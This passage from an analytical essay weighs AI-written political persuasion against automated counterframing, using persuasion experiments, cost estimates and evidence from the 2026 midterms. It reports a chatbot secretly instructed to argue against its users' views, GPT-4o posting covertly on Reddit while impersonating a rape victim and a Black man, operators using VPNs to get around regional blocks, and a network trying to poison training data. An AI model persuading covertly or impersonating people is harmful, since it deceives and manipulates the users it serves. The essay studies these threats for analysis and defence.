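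Companies that run popular chatbots might seem better placed because they already have an audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such a company could shift political views. They built a chatbot platform with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 people entered the main experiment.

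For one group, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fit naturally. Everyone else used the normal chatbot, but at the end of the study some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

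Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When support for a payment of $1,500 a month was treated as a vote, the hidden arguments changed 1% of votes, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed 21%.

Limited reach explains part of the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with the hidden-persuasion group, even though the researchers had chosen the subject because it connects easily to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

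The arguments also had little effect when people did hear them. Being in the hidden-persuasion group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument at least once. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for those who heard it because of the instruction, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

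The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect right away. If that effect shrank to 40% of its original size within a month, as the effects of some earlier chatbot conversations did, it would be 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the hidden effect. Velez and colleagues canceled a planned follow-up survey, so the experiment can't show how long either effect lasted.

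Quiet persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In a pilot on the same platform, paid participants talked about social media with a chatbot that presented it more favorably to some of them. That group's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

The main experiment is also relevant to counterframing, because the hidden chatbot argued against views that people already held. A company that slipped counterframes into its assistant's answers would likewise have few openings to do so. To have a larger effect, it would have to raise politics more often, and people would be more likely to notice.

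### What attention costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In their two experiments with 10,417 participants in total, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people. They then estimated the cost of persuading one voter outside an experiment.

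The estimate for advertisements starts with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points and assumes that only 1% of it would survive in ordinary life. An ad would then win one vote for every 2,000 views. At $50 per thousand views, each vote would cost $100.

To estimate the cost of a conversation, researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations. Each cost $3.68, including about five cents of computing. If one conversation in 20 wins a vote, each vote costs $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting from a paid survey panel lowered it to $48.

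Chatbots look cheaper in these figures because Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation keeps all of its experimental effect in ordinary life, while an advertisement keeps only 1%. The 12 experts they surveyed gave a median estimate of 14% for advertisements, which would lower the cost of a vote won by advertising to about $7. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, chatbot persuasion would cost roughly $340 to $530 a vote.

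The breakdown of costs is more reliable than the ranking. Nearly all of the $3.68 went to getting someone to talk, so generating the text for free would have saved either side only about 1%. It is also hard to get many people to talk. The ad that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, but only 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages.

Defending can also cost more because a counterframe has to reach the people who saw the original frame. If 2% of residents saw the public-safety story and the campaign for the rally can't tell which ones, it has to buy about 50 views to reach one of them. At five cents a view, the campaign pays $2.50 to reach someone the attacker reached for five cents.

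Let *s* be the share of the reply's viewers who had also seen the frame. If a view costs both sides the same, the defender pays 1/(*sk*) times as much to remove a point of the shift as the attacker paid to create it. If a platform shows the reply under the original post, *s* is close to 1, and a reply with a *k* of 1 would cost about as much per point as the attack.

The other 49 views could still help a campaign that only wants to win the vote, because they may persuade people who never saw the story. But the town's average could then return to 50 while most of the story's readers remained as persuaded by it as before, so the counterframing wouldn't have neutralized the story's effect on them.

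### Why so little AI persuasion is visible

Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots are more persuasive than champion debaters, yet there is little sign of this outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that the difficulty of getting attention limits AI's influence "for good and ill". If so, the same limit applies to automated counterframes.

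Tadepalli makes a similar case using the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and a few used chatbots to canvass voters by text. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, so at most about three in a thousand targeted voters did so.

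Tadepalli also cites the election results. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, even though Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. The expected effects may also be too small to show up in results. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their chatbot ad to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. That could decide a very close race, but it is too small for a poll to detect.

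Successful counterframing would also leave the totals unchanged. If two campaigns each moved voters by a point in opposite directions, the result would look the same as if neither had moved anyone. This is unlikely to explain the lack of a visible effect from AI advertisements in the midterms, because Republicans accounted for a large share of the spending. Ordinary Democratic campaigning could still have offset some of the advertisements' effect.

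The best evidence against the skeptics is a covert test on Reddit, discussed in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The AI also posed as a rape victim and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

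The test shows that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study. But users of that forum come looking for counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. Linch still thinks AI is overall between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive ability, and gives more weight to its apparently small real-world effect than to experiments.

The skeptics' evidence also covers only persuasion that someone noticed. An operation that worked well and stayed hidden would not appear in OpenAI's reports or in anyone's impression of obvious bots. Still, finding an audience is the hard part in the Meta ads, the campaign texts and the hidden-persuasion experiment. The defender has the same difficulty and must also find the attacker's audience.

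### Platforms and model makers

A platform can largely remove that extra need because it knows who saw each post, and it can also limit the attacker's reach. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms look for signs of coordination, such as suspiciously similar activity across accounts, instead of judging what the posts say. This suits frames particularly well because a platform can remove a thousand fake accounts that all complain about crowded schools without deciding whether the schools are too crowded, and residents who make the same complaint can keep posting.

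The method has limits because genuine protests often involve sudden bursts of similar posts, and a swarm can imitate the irregular habits of real people. Platforms may not try very hard, since fake accounts add to the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want outside audits and financial penalties, but they warn that governments could use such rules to punish platforms selectively.

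Model makers have less control. OpenAI closed the accounts in the operations it exposed, but only after the operators had used them. It doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the Dark Clark operators got around that with VPNs, which hide a user's location. An operator can also switch to a downloaded model.

Models could prevent some persuasion by refusing to write it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, finds that leading models will try to persuade people even on dangerous subjects, and calls this a gap in current safeguards. Closing that gap would do little about political framing, which is usually legal and often reasonable. A model that refused to write any one-sided argument about the town's rally would refuse the rally's defenders as well as its opponents.

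If the company itself is the attacker, outsiders have a better chance of catching it. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. Users in their study who got the hidden arguments were also about 0.12 standard deviations more likely to call the platform biased and 0.11 less willing to keep using it, although they didn't actually use it less during the study.

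Attackers may also try to influence the models that would write the replies. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The sites seem to be aimed mainly at programs that collect text for training language models. If this works, a model asked to answer a Russian frame might already have learned some of that frame from its training data.

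### When nobody trusts anything

A defender could answer every frame and still lose if the attacker's aim was to spread distrust. According to Schroeder and colleagues, this was one of the Internet Research Agency's goals, and some attackers may welcome exposure because it makes people wonder what else is fake. They warn that a flood of AI-written replies, even honest and labeled ones, could bury human voices and cause the collapse the replies were meant to prevent.

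They expect several changes if people come to believe that much of what they read online is machine-made. Some users would retreat into private groups, where an outside reply is less likely to reach them. Readers and ranking systems might also rely more on fame, follower counts and verification badges, which would favor politicians and celebrities over ordinary residents. Professional news organizations could also gain if people turned to them as more accountable sources.

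There is little direct evidence on how far such a loss of trust would go. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, people noticed more bias but didn't trust the platform measurably less. But they used one slightly slanted chatbot for eight weeks, a mild test compared with years of automated argument from every side.

A general loss of trust would weaken frames as well as counterframes, so it might shrink the shift in opinion that remains after counterframing. But it would also weaken accurate warnings about a contaminated well or a change in polling hours. It would hurt a health department, which needs people's trust, more than an attacker who only wants people to stop believing things.

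### Where each side leads

Going first helps most when people must decide soon and the frame reaches them where a reply can't, such as in a private group or a conversation with a chatbot. It also helps on prominent issues, where people then choose to read more that agrees with the frame. By the time they see a reply, *k* may have fallen to 0.2, so even a reply that reached everyone would leave 8 of the original 10 points.

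The defender does best when its reply appears beside the frame and is at least as persuasive. On an obscure issue, the defender can also gain the advantage by reaching people shortly before they decide, since people who have read little between the two messages tend to follow the latest one. If the frame rests on a false claim, the defender can rebut that claim too. In these cases, the attacker may gain only a shift in opinion that barely lasts until the reply.

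Defenders can sometimes go first, but only against frames they can predict. Election officials can expect rumors of fraud, and the campaign for the rally can expect someone to mention violence. If they make a strong case early, the attacker has to reach the same people and change an opinion they have already formed.

Neither side leads on many AI-written posts because hardly anyone reads them, and replying can increase the total shift in opinion. Suppose a post shifts 100 readers by 10 points each, for a total of 1,000 points. A defender then publishes a reply that repeats the frame to 10,000 people who had never seen it. Even if the reply removes 98% of the shift, each of them still moves 0.2 points, for a total of 2,000, twice the effect of the original post. When a campaign has a small audience, as the Burke Institute's seems to have had, a defender may do better to report the accounts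 than to reply.
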